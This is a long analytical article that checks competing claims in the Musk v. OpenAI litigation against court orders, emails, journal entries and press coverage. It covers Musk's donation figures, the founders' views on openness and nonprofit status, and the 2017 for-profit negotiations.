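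It is easy to read too much into a judge's order. To decide OpenAI's request for a ruling without trial, Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk and draw every justified inference in his favour. When she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk, she meant that a jury might reasonably read them that way. She did not find that he deceived anyone. The order is more useful for checking undisputed facts. In a footnote, she explains that the parties may disagree about the "import or framing of the facts" she sets out, but not about whether those facts exist.

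An exhibit is a better source than a court order that quotes it. In the copy of the order on FindLaw, the judge writes that Brockman assured Musk "via email to Shivon Zilis" that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. But the words the judge quotes appear in an email that Zilis wrote to Musk on 22 September 2017, passing on what Brockman and Sutskever had told her. They are good evidence of what Musk was told, but somewhat weaker evidence of what Brockman said.

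Press reports rank below all of these as evidence of what happened. In her pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. McCauley, Toner's former colleague on the board, had answered questions about the article in her deposition, and the judge also excluded the passages that quoted it, calling them a "backdoor". But she allowed questions to Toner about the article the two directors had written in The Economist. The rules of evidence don't bind someone checking a podcast, but the reasoning is sound, because witnesses can answer only for their own words.

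Complaints and briefs rank last as evidence because lawyers write them to win. They still help readers find the relevant exhibits, and the concessions in them can be useful. But a lawyer's assertion may be legally defensible and still mislead non-lawyers, as OpenAI's argument about Musk's donations did.

### How much Musk gave

Musk, OpenAI and the press have put Musk's contribution at anywhere from nothing to $100 million, compared with a pledge of up to $1 billion. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

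In November 2015 Brockman was drafting the announcement of the new laboratory, with a plan to raise $100 million. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, quote Musk's objection that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In December OpenAI publicly announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion" between them. Musk had therefore offered a guarantee, and the amount he would owe depended on how much the others gave. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had announced Musk himself would give as much as $1 billion, which is the most he could have owed. He accepted that description at trial: "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes."

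Musk's $100 million figure referred to money he said he had already given. On 15 March 2023 he tweeted that he was confused about how "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Two months later, around the time of his CNBC interview, he halved the figure, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). It is best to quote the lower figure from a recording or CNBC's transcript, since "about $50 million" is easier to defend than a flat $50 million. The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* also covered the lower figure and added that another report could trace only around $15 million to him.

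OpenAI first gave a public figure in a March 2024 post, where it reported raising "less than $45 million" from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $45 million in some later coverage may come from that upper limit.

The best figure for Musk's contributions to OpenAI is the approximately $38 million in the judge's order. It covers $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Eight quarterly payments would total $40 million before any rent, so Musk cannot have paid in every quarter of both years. Five payments plus the rent total $37.7 million, which fits his testimony that he stopped the quarterly gifts after becoming suspicious in 2017.

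News reports often describe the $38 million imprecisely. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that Musk gave all of it before he left the board in February 2018. According to the judge's order, he paid just under $10 million of it after he left, as rent, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes him as "investing" the money, but he received no stake in return. After the January hearing, The Republic reported $40 million and four Tesla cars. The $40 million looks like rounding, and the cars are a separate gift. Musk told the jury that he had "paid full price for the Teslas".

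The figure of zero comes from OpenAI's lawyers, who wrote in the company's request for summary judgment that "Musk did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). They argued that Musk had no right to sue because he gave through intermediaries, which were the real donors. He first gave through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may recommend which charity receives it.

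The judge disagreed. The funds had made the gifts on Musk's recommendation, and neither side could point to a case in which an intermediary had failed to pass on his money. The indirect route may also explain the $15 million, because someone searching public filings for gifts from Musk to OpenAI would miss money that arrived under another name.

When Savitt asked Musk under cross-examination whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion, Musk talked about his reputation and his ideas, and said OpenAI would not exist without him. He gave the $38 million figure after the judge told him to answer. According to press accounts, Savitt also pointed out that Musk had claimed $100 million in his deposition. If the deposition transcript confirms this, Musk gave two figures under oath, and only the lower one matches the payment records.

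Payment records that neither side disputes support the $38 million figure, as does Musk's own admission, which did not help his case with the jury. As statements about cash, the $100 million figure is contradicted and the $50 million figure is about a third too high. Musk's reputation and help with recruiting may well have been worth more than the money, but no document gives their value, and the tweet was about what he "donated". The pledge of up to $1 billion is also supported, but OpenAI's tax filings show only about $133.2 million in contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020.

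We can also use these figures to check Musk's claim, in a November 2023 interview with Fridman, that he had provided "all of the funding in the beginning". In Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, Musk complains that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". The notes are second-hand, but Brockman had no obvious reason to play down Musk's share in a private journal. The 70 percent is also compatible with the later totals, in which Musk's $38 million is only about 29 percent of everything OpenAI received up to 2020, because other donors gave much more after he stopped his quarterly payments. If "the beginning" means the first two years, the documents indicate that Musk provided most of the funding but not all of it.

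## Why OpenAI was founded and what "open" meant

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation."

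Over the next ten months the founders worked out by email the laboratory's purpose, its legal form and how much of its research it would share. Musk later summed this up by telling the jury in April 2026, as he had said on CNBC in 2023, that the opposite of Google would be "An open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His summary makes three claims, and the emails support some of them better than others.

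### A rival to Google

The founders plainly wanted an alternative to Google. Altman mentioned Google in his first email, and Musk repeatedly brought up DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In November 2015 Musk proposed the name "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to offer recruits. Musk told him to offer more, and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote this to colleagues seven years before he told the story to an interviewer.

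In the January 2026 order on FindLaw, Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated it as undisputed that the founders had concluded "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The phrase matches Altman's first email.

It is less clear that they wanted a "counterweight", as Musk put it in 2023. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". Building AGI first would mean beating Google, which is a larger aim than balancing it. On launch day Musk told the staff that rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that OpenAI would "prevail" if it hired the best people. The emails also contain the more modest aim. In April 2016, when The New York Times asked him for a comment, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

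OpenAI did not present itself to the public as Google's opponent. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group" and move the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". The announcement OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December does not name Google, though readers could guess who was in the lead. So when Brockman left Google out of his 2019 interview with Fridman, he was telling the story much as he had from the start. The founders also did not object to large technology companies in general, since the announcement lists Amazon Web Services among the donors.

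The record therefore supports the claim that the founders created OpenAI to counter Google. Musk's description of himself as the "prime mover" is harder to accept, because Altman made the first written proposal. But the emails don't settle who had the idea. Musk could fairly reply that he and Altman may have talked before May, and that Altman wrote to him because he was already known for worrying about AI.

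"After I recruited Ilya [Sutskever]", Musk testified, Page never spoke to him again. On the morning of the announcement, however, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that he "just gave his word". Musk had offered to telephone anyone who was wavering, and he may well have done the earlier persuading. Brockman's later mention of the numbers Google "threw at Ilya" supports Musk's account that Google fought to keep Sutskever.

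### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's account of what prompted OpenAI's founding is much harder to check. He testified that he once asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", he told the jury. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that he traced the founding to that conversation. He said Google had the money, the computers and the talent at the time, and The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* quotes him as saying "There was no counterbalance".

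Other writers disagree about when the quarrel happened. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. The New York Times puts it at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, where some of the thirty or so guests gathered round to listen. The date affects what the quarrel could have caused. If Isaacson is right, about two years passed before Altman made the first written proposal for a laboratory. If the Times is right, the quarrel cannot have led Musk to agree to the laboratory, because Altman had already sent his proposal and Musk had agreed to a detailed version of it on 24 June.

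Musk's best answer is that he was describing a long-running argument rather than a single evening. He told Carlson about repeated late-night talks at Page's house, and "speciesist" may be the part he remembers best. This explanation would fit either date, and also the emails, in which he is intensely afraid of DeepMind from the first months.

But neither Altman's proposal nor Musk's messages about DeepMind mention Page, so these documents can't confirm or refute what Page said at a party. The claim that this conversation is "the reason OpenAI exists" is incomplete at best, because it leaves out Altman's email. If the newspaper's dating is right, the claim is wrong.

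### The choice of a nonprofit

Altman had a charity of some kind in mind from the beginning. In his first email he suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people building it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Under his more detailed plan of 24 June, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so they could become rich without their wealth depending on what they built. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

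This is good evidence for Musk's side. Altman was deliberately separating the researchers' financial interest from the technology because he thought it would "eliminate some of the conflict". He would have had no reason to do that if he saw the nonprofit as only a tax arrangement.

In the autumn, however, Musk had second thoughts about the structure. When Altman discussed money with him in October, Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On 20 November, Altman sent him a plan for "YC AI", a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Musk disliked the connection with Y Combinator and thought paying people partly in its stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He then wrote, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit."

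Musk was therefore proposing a for-profit OpenAI eighteen days before it registered as a charity, and on its face his version gave the nonprofit less power than it later had over the capped-profit arm. He didn't press the idea. Later that month he wanted "an independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It would still aim for "revenue in excess of costs at some point", he wrote, but any surplus would stay in its reserves. At least one founder thus expected OpenAI to earn money somehow, which also complicates Altman's statement to Fridman that the founders began before they had "any idea" of making products. Musk did not say, however, what OpenAI would sell.

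The final documents are much firmer than the emails. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed in California, includes its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it. Under the certificate, OpenAI has no shares and does not exist for anyone's private gain. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it closes, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for public use. The certificate neither permits nor forbids owning a for-profit company.

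Musk and Altman also exchanged drafts of the announcement on 8 December, the day the certificate was filed. Musk's draft described a laboratory "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" and said that "the goal and the structure are right". The founders kept the second phrase in the published version, along with his idea about returns in slightly different words. They also wrote that OpenAI would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and they dropped his admission that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, so it's sensible to read its high-minded passages partly as recruitment.

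OpenAI and Musk have both described the choice of a nonprofit as a means to an end rather than a matter of principle. In a letter defending its restructuring to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the founders had thought a charity "would be the most effective vehicle" for their mission. OpenAI wrote this ten years after the founding and had an obvious interest in treating the charity as a tool, but Musk's explanation is fairly similar. According to Bloomberg, he told the jury that they had set up a nonprofit because he worried about safety and did not want companies like Google to have sole control of AI. In December 2016, a year after the launch, he told colleagues at Neuralink that the nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it lacked urgency.

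The founders did choose a nonprofit and gave moral reasons for it in public, but Musk's claim is incomplete because he had argued for an ordinary company first. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers used weaker evidence on this point. Savitt got Musk to agree that all his other companies are for-profit, and Musk retorted that he thought he had started a nonprofit with OpenAI, "but they stole the charity" (Robertson (2026), reporting live for The Verge). What Musk did with xAI in 2023 is little evidence of what he believed in 2015.

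His strongest reply is that OpenAI was already a charity when it first received money, whatever Musk had suggested in November. Its registration form gives 7 January 2016 as the date it first received any assets, and by then the founders had filed the certificate and published the announcement. People can also make a binding promise for practical reasons. These emails mostly show why the founders chose a nonprofit, which is a separate question from whether they were free to change it later.

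### "Open source" in the founding papers

OpenAI replaced the purpose clause in its certificate in April 2020, so anyone researching what "open" meant needs to check which version they are reading. OpenAI quoted both versions in its request for summary judgment.

| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Funding for "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
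| Sharing | OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |

The change matters a great deal to Musk's case because a company that sells access to its models can argue that it is distributing the technology, but can't easily argue that it is open-sourcing it.

The Verge's list of trial exhibits describes Exhibit 16 as the articles that OpenAI filed on 8 December 2015, but the purpose clause it quotes is from 2020. The two versions were mixed up either in the reporting or in the exhibit itself. A reader who relied on that entry would conclude that the founders never put "open source" in the certificate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged state attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control, also relies on the later purpose, though a footnote correctly dates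 it to April 2020. The same wording appears in the charter on OpenAI's website.

OpenAI's lawyers went further and wrote that the founders had discussed this mission before they incorporated the company. That is a fair paraphrase, since the 2015 announcement also includes the goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole". But the same sentence in the announcement includes a promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the 2020 clause has no equivalent.

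The opposite error also occurs. In her summary of the founding, Gonzalez Rogers quoted the 2015 promise to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" but left out "when applicable". The founders had promised only to try to open source technology in suitable cases.

KTVU's *Live updates* on the closing arguments can be read as dating the change to 2022, but OpenAI's filing gives April 2020. The date matters because the time limit on Musk's claims depended on what he could have known before August 2021, so a public amendment hurts his case if it was made in 2020 but not if it was made in 2022. April 2020 was also five months before his last payment, which was for rent.

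The announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), promised less than the certificate. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents, but it did not promise to release everything. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted on the day OpenAI was announced, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now has "as possible", without "safely". OpenAI probably edited the sentence later. If so, it removed a word that helps its own case, because the original made wide distribution depend on safety from the first day.

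Musk's best document is OpenAI's September 2016 application for tax exemption, which he did not write. In it, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". OpenAI also said it would "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. That sentence does not include the qualifier "when applicable". OpenAI added that it meant to keep ownership of its intellectual property, which is compatible with open-source licensing because a program's owner is the one who licenses it.

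### What the founders told each other

The founders had been more cautious in private all along. Altman's June 2015 plan, which Musk accepted in full, included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". The 20 November plan added that the board would have to approve the release of any dangerous technology. When Musk explained his suggested name "Freemind" that month, he wrote of "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all". That is closer to Altman's 2024 definition of openness, putting powerful tools in people's hands for free, than to publishing code. Musk also claims that he named OpenAI. The November messages show that he and Altman were both suggesting names, and that Altman liked "Axon", but they do not show who thought of "OpenAI".

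The founders discussed the question on 2 January 2016. Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to a blog post arguing the same. Musk forwarded the message to the other three. Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that nobody has time to react. He argued that if that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. It would therefore make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

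Musk approved the same position again in March, when WIRED was checking facts for an article on OpenAI. Brockman sent him two answers to see whether they matched what Musk would say. Brockman had written that the best approach in the short term was "giving away our research", but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", though OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk replied, "Sounds good". This is stronger evidence of a considered view than his earlier one-word reply, sent quickly on a holiday weekend, because this time he was approving a statement for publication.

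In cross-examination, Savitt confronted Musk with the "yup" and asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said. When shown emails about closing the technology, he said Altman and others had reassured him, according to Daily Sabah.

An email from Ilya Sutskever, who ran the research, contradicts Musk's claim that "open" was supposed to mean open source. Sutskever defined the word differently within a month of the launch, and Musk agreed with him. But open-sourcing was one of OpenAI's stated purposes, and Altman's account is incomplete because he leaves that out. Altman's definition fits Sutskever's email fairly well, but someone who had read only the certificate or the tax application would not have guessed it. Outsiders took OpenAI to be open in the ordinary sense. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted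 that its donors had funded "an open effort" so that it could build something closed and for-profit.

Sutskever also wrote in his email, awkwardly for OpenAI, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". The emails give no sign that researchers who took less money to join an open laboratory were told that its leaders expected it to become less open.

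Musk's best defence is that he agreed to secrecy for one reason only. Sutskever and Brockman were both talking about withholding dangerous technology, and neither mentioned protecting a product or giving one company exclusive rights. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". That was more than two years before his first interview on the subject, and the view doesn't conflict with his "Yup". To rebut this defence, OpenAI would need documents showing that it kept its later models closed because they were dangerous. According to KTVU, its lawyer Sarah Eddy gave a different reason in her closing argument, which was that publishing the technology would have sped up competitors' progress. That could be a safety argument or a commercial one, and we can't tell which from the emails of 2015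 and 2016.

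## Who wanted a for-profit company in 2017

Musk told the jury that he thought he had started a nonprofit and that the others "stole it", as Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk had accepted a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman had told Fridman much the same in 2024. Musk left out 2017 in his own account to Fridman.

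The emails and texts from 2017 support most of OpenAI's reply. Musk wanted a for-profit company and wanted to be in charge of it. But the people he later sued also wanted a for-profit, and one of them had to explain to a jury nine years later what he had written in his journal about money and honesty.

### Doubts about the nonprofit form

Musk seems to have been the first founder to question OpenAI's nonprofit structure after the launch. In a December 2016 email to Neuralink colleagues, Exhibit 559 at the trial, he called the structure a possible mistake. He also wrote that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI would not catch up. Earlier that year Brockman had told him that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". Musk did not object and asked only who at Google had called.

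Sutskever argued for raising much more money. On 12 July 2017 he wrote to Musk and Brockman that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He reasoned that researchers lose track of longer experiments and use bigger models when experiments finish sooner. He concluded that hardware speed limited what anyone could discover, and that most of what OpenAI needed would "ultimately require large amounts of capital".

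The next evening Brockman texted Zilis about a conversation with Musk. They had discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips, and then OpenAI's legal structure. According to Brockman, Musk said the nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. This account is second-hand, but Brockman wrote it within hours to someone who worked for Musk and could have checked it with him.

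On 21 July Musk sent the two men a news article about China's plans for AI and suggested it was "another reason to change course". Brockman answered with a timetable, which The Verge lists among the trial exhibits. Under it, OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date. Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own.

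Musk called a meeting on 11 August, the day an OpenAI program beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." Later that month Zilis and Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, discussed the paperwork for a for-profit branch. Zilis explained that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely", and added that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it". Birchall also told Musk that he had held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it.

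### Shares and board seats

Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk the open questions Brockman and Sutskever had raised with her over the weekend, under seven headings. They would accept Musk having more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. They wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Brockman still leaned towards equal shares for the founders, and Zilis told Musk that she disagreed with Brockman.

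Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power passing to a wider group after two or three years. Musk replied within minutes, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

The talks went on anyway. In texts between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September, one of them described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. An ownership table that Birchall sent Musk that month gave him 51.20 percent, and gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. That left just under 16 percent, including the employees' shares.

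Birchall described the table with the 51.20 percent figure as one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing", not as Musk's demand, though they had probably drawn it up to fit what Musk had told them. When Brockman sent a proposed table for approval in another September email, Musk wrote back, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this." The Verge does not report which terms he disliked, or whether this was the same table.

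The argument over board seats mattered more. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for the other three founders, so they could have blocked Musk by voting together. On 13 September Musk asked for four seats out of seven, which would have let him outvote them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen members. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would be a quarter, which he called his "min comfort level".

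But Musk also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked new directors, so he would have kept control until he chose to give it up. He may not have intended that. In the same email he wrote that boards of sensible people rarely come down to a close vote, and that if everyone else they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose". Still, Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee, and Musk was only telling them how he expected the board to behave.

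### The call about a "philanthropic endeavor"

During these negotiations, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had a phone call that both sides later quoted. Musk's lawyers quoted the words "philanthropic endeavor" from it in a filing, probably the brief covered in MLex's *Musk argues Microsoft, OpenAI can't avoid US suit over recapitalization* (2025). They claimed that he had "insisted" that OpenAI "remain" one, but those two words were the lawyers' own.

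In the longer extract that OpenAI published in January 2026, Brockman begins by asking how much time Musk will have. Musk answers that the project is his "top priority". He also says that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" in moving to a philanthropic B-corp or ordinary company.

Sutskever then considers keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company beside it, but he prefers a new entity that, unlike an ordinary company, would be "beholden" to the mission. Musk agrees and says he had never heard of a B-corp "until sam brought it up". He would not close the nonprofit. They agree to keep the name OpenAI, and Musk promises to work out the details the next day.

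So Musk was not insisting on a charity, and he was the one in a hurry. His lawyers acknowledged in the same paragraph of their filing that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm. The longer text does not show that Musk was cynical, since he wanted the new company to have a public purpose and the charity to survive.

In its commentary, OpenAI also claims more than the notes support. It says Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Today the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of it. In the extract, nobody discusses what the nonprofit would own or control, and the terms Musk was seeking that month would have given him control. OpenAI also credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with suggesting that the company should be tied to the mission, although Musk had called it philanthropic in his opening remark.

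Musk acted on the call that month, texting Zilis and others, "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp". He explained that he had promised this to Brockman and Sutskever, and added that there was "still no word from Sam Altman". The certificate for a public benefit corporation is dated 15 September 2017. The Verge gives the company's name as OpenAI, Inc., which is also the charity's name, so anyone citing the certificate should check the name on the document. According to OpenAI, Musk created the company.

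### The email that ended the talks

Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable", to work with him. But they objected that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They noted that he had said he did not want such control, yet had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while claiming to hate being one. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that since Musk feared Hassabis might create one, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

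They criticized Altman too. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote. They said his stated reasons had changed and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. But they credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to drop the question.

They then admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed Musk on control because they believed their shares were good enough. They also admitted that they had not spoken their "full truth during the negotiation".

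Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He gave them a choice: "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. In a second message, he said he was not trying to force them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". He did not mention that his office had been holding back the quarterly donation since August.

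This exchange is the best evidence for OpenAI's version. Musk had been setting up a for-profit company until the week his co-founders objected to his control of it, and he insisted on a nonprofit only after they objected. His best answer is that the email he was replying to gave him a reason to stop trusting them. In it, two men whose salaries his donations helped to pay told him that they had been thinking about their financial return and had not been fully honest. He could have sincerely wanted a for-profit with partners he trusted, then wanted the money kept in a charity once he stopped trusting them.

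Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". She added that Altman had lost a good deal of trust in the other two, had found their messages "childish at times", and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

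Zilis also reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. She added that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the effective altruism movement, had disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

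The main source for October is OpenAI's own account. According to OpenAI, Zilis said that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit on three conditions: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. They never accepted. OpenAI says Zilis also told them that Musk might still consider a B-corp in six to nine months. If Musk did say that, his insistence on a nonprofit was partly a tactic. But OpenAI published no message from October to support this part of its account, which it gave while fighting Musk in court.

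### Brockman's journal of 6 November

By early November, Musk was pressing for a merger with Tesla. Brockman's journal entry for November 6, which OpenAI published at length but with a gap, starts with Brockman, Altman and Sutskever discussing how to respond. Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". He told Brockman and Sutskever that if they would be unhappy in a nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but thought he could be happy with either. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp."

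Brockman then considered what to tell Musk, in a passage that contains the most disputed words in the case. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He was deciding not to give Musk a private assurance that would be false if they soon chose a b-corp. In the next lines he drafted what they would say instead, that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* misreported this, saying that Brockman had described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie".

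The lines a little further down are less favorable to Brockman. He wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", after which "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Brockman was imagining a future quarrel, so this does not prove that he had already deceived Musk. But the word "correctly" shows that he expected to deserve the accusation.

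Musk's lawyers quoted that sentence only up to "still wanting to do the for profit", but the journal continues "just without him". The missing words make Brockman look worse because they show that he wanted to exclude Musk. They also weaken Musk's case, since "still" and "just without him" make sense only if the founders had earlier planned a for-profit that included him.

The meeting with Musk went better than Brockman had feared. Brockman noted afterwards, according to the January order on FindLaw, that they had told Musk they wanted to achieve more as a nonprofit and to raise money for it. Musk thought they had no chance of raising the sum they would eventually need. According to the notes, he predicted that donors who saw "the $10B" would "run to the hills", but he was "super supportive of us trying".

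Brockman then wrote that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning to convert it to a B-corp without Musk, and called the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". As written, Brockman was arguing against the conversion in a moment of goodwill, though Musk's side used the line as a confession. It doesn't support the idea that the charity legally belonged to Musk, whom Brockman mentioned because he felt he owed him something. The line is damaging because OpenAI did create a for-profit company without Musk sixteen months later. Musk had resigned in between, and whether that changed the morality of it remains open.

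OpenAI reads the whole entry as being about Musk's October conditions. It says Brockman and Sutskever refused them because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert later, and that "no one ever lied to Elon". Other documents give this some support. Musk had demanded a "firm commitment" in September, and Zilis had reported that Brockman and Sutskever knew they had to offer a guarantee. But the conditions do not appear in the published extract, and Brockman judged honesty by whether OpenAI would still be a nonprofit in three months.

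Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, read the journal as evidence of "knowingly false assurances". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that he used the phrase after the January ruling. His strongest support is that a few days after the meeting, Brockman wrote under the heading "our plan" that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit". The resolution to try the nonprofit had therefore lasted less than two weeks, at least in private.

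Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May 2026. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he called the entries expressions of frustration, not a concrete plan, and Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. Brockman also said he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026). The documents from 2017 are consistent with that denial if "committed" means a binding promise. In September he said only that he would like to continue, and in November he resolved not to say more. Musk could still reasonably have taken the September message as reassurance, especially since it reached him alongside Altman's.

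### How the judge used the journal

OpenAI had argued in its request for summary judgment that there was "no evidence" that Musk's co-founders misled him in 2017. Its lawyers also said that a remark about enthusiasm is not a statement of fact, and so cannot be fraud. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this. Under California law, anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can count as a false statement. Brockman's private intentions therefore mattered, and the judge cited the 6 November entry as something a jury might read as showing intent to deceive.

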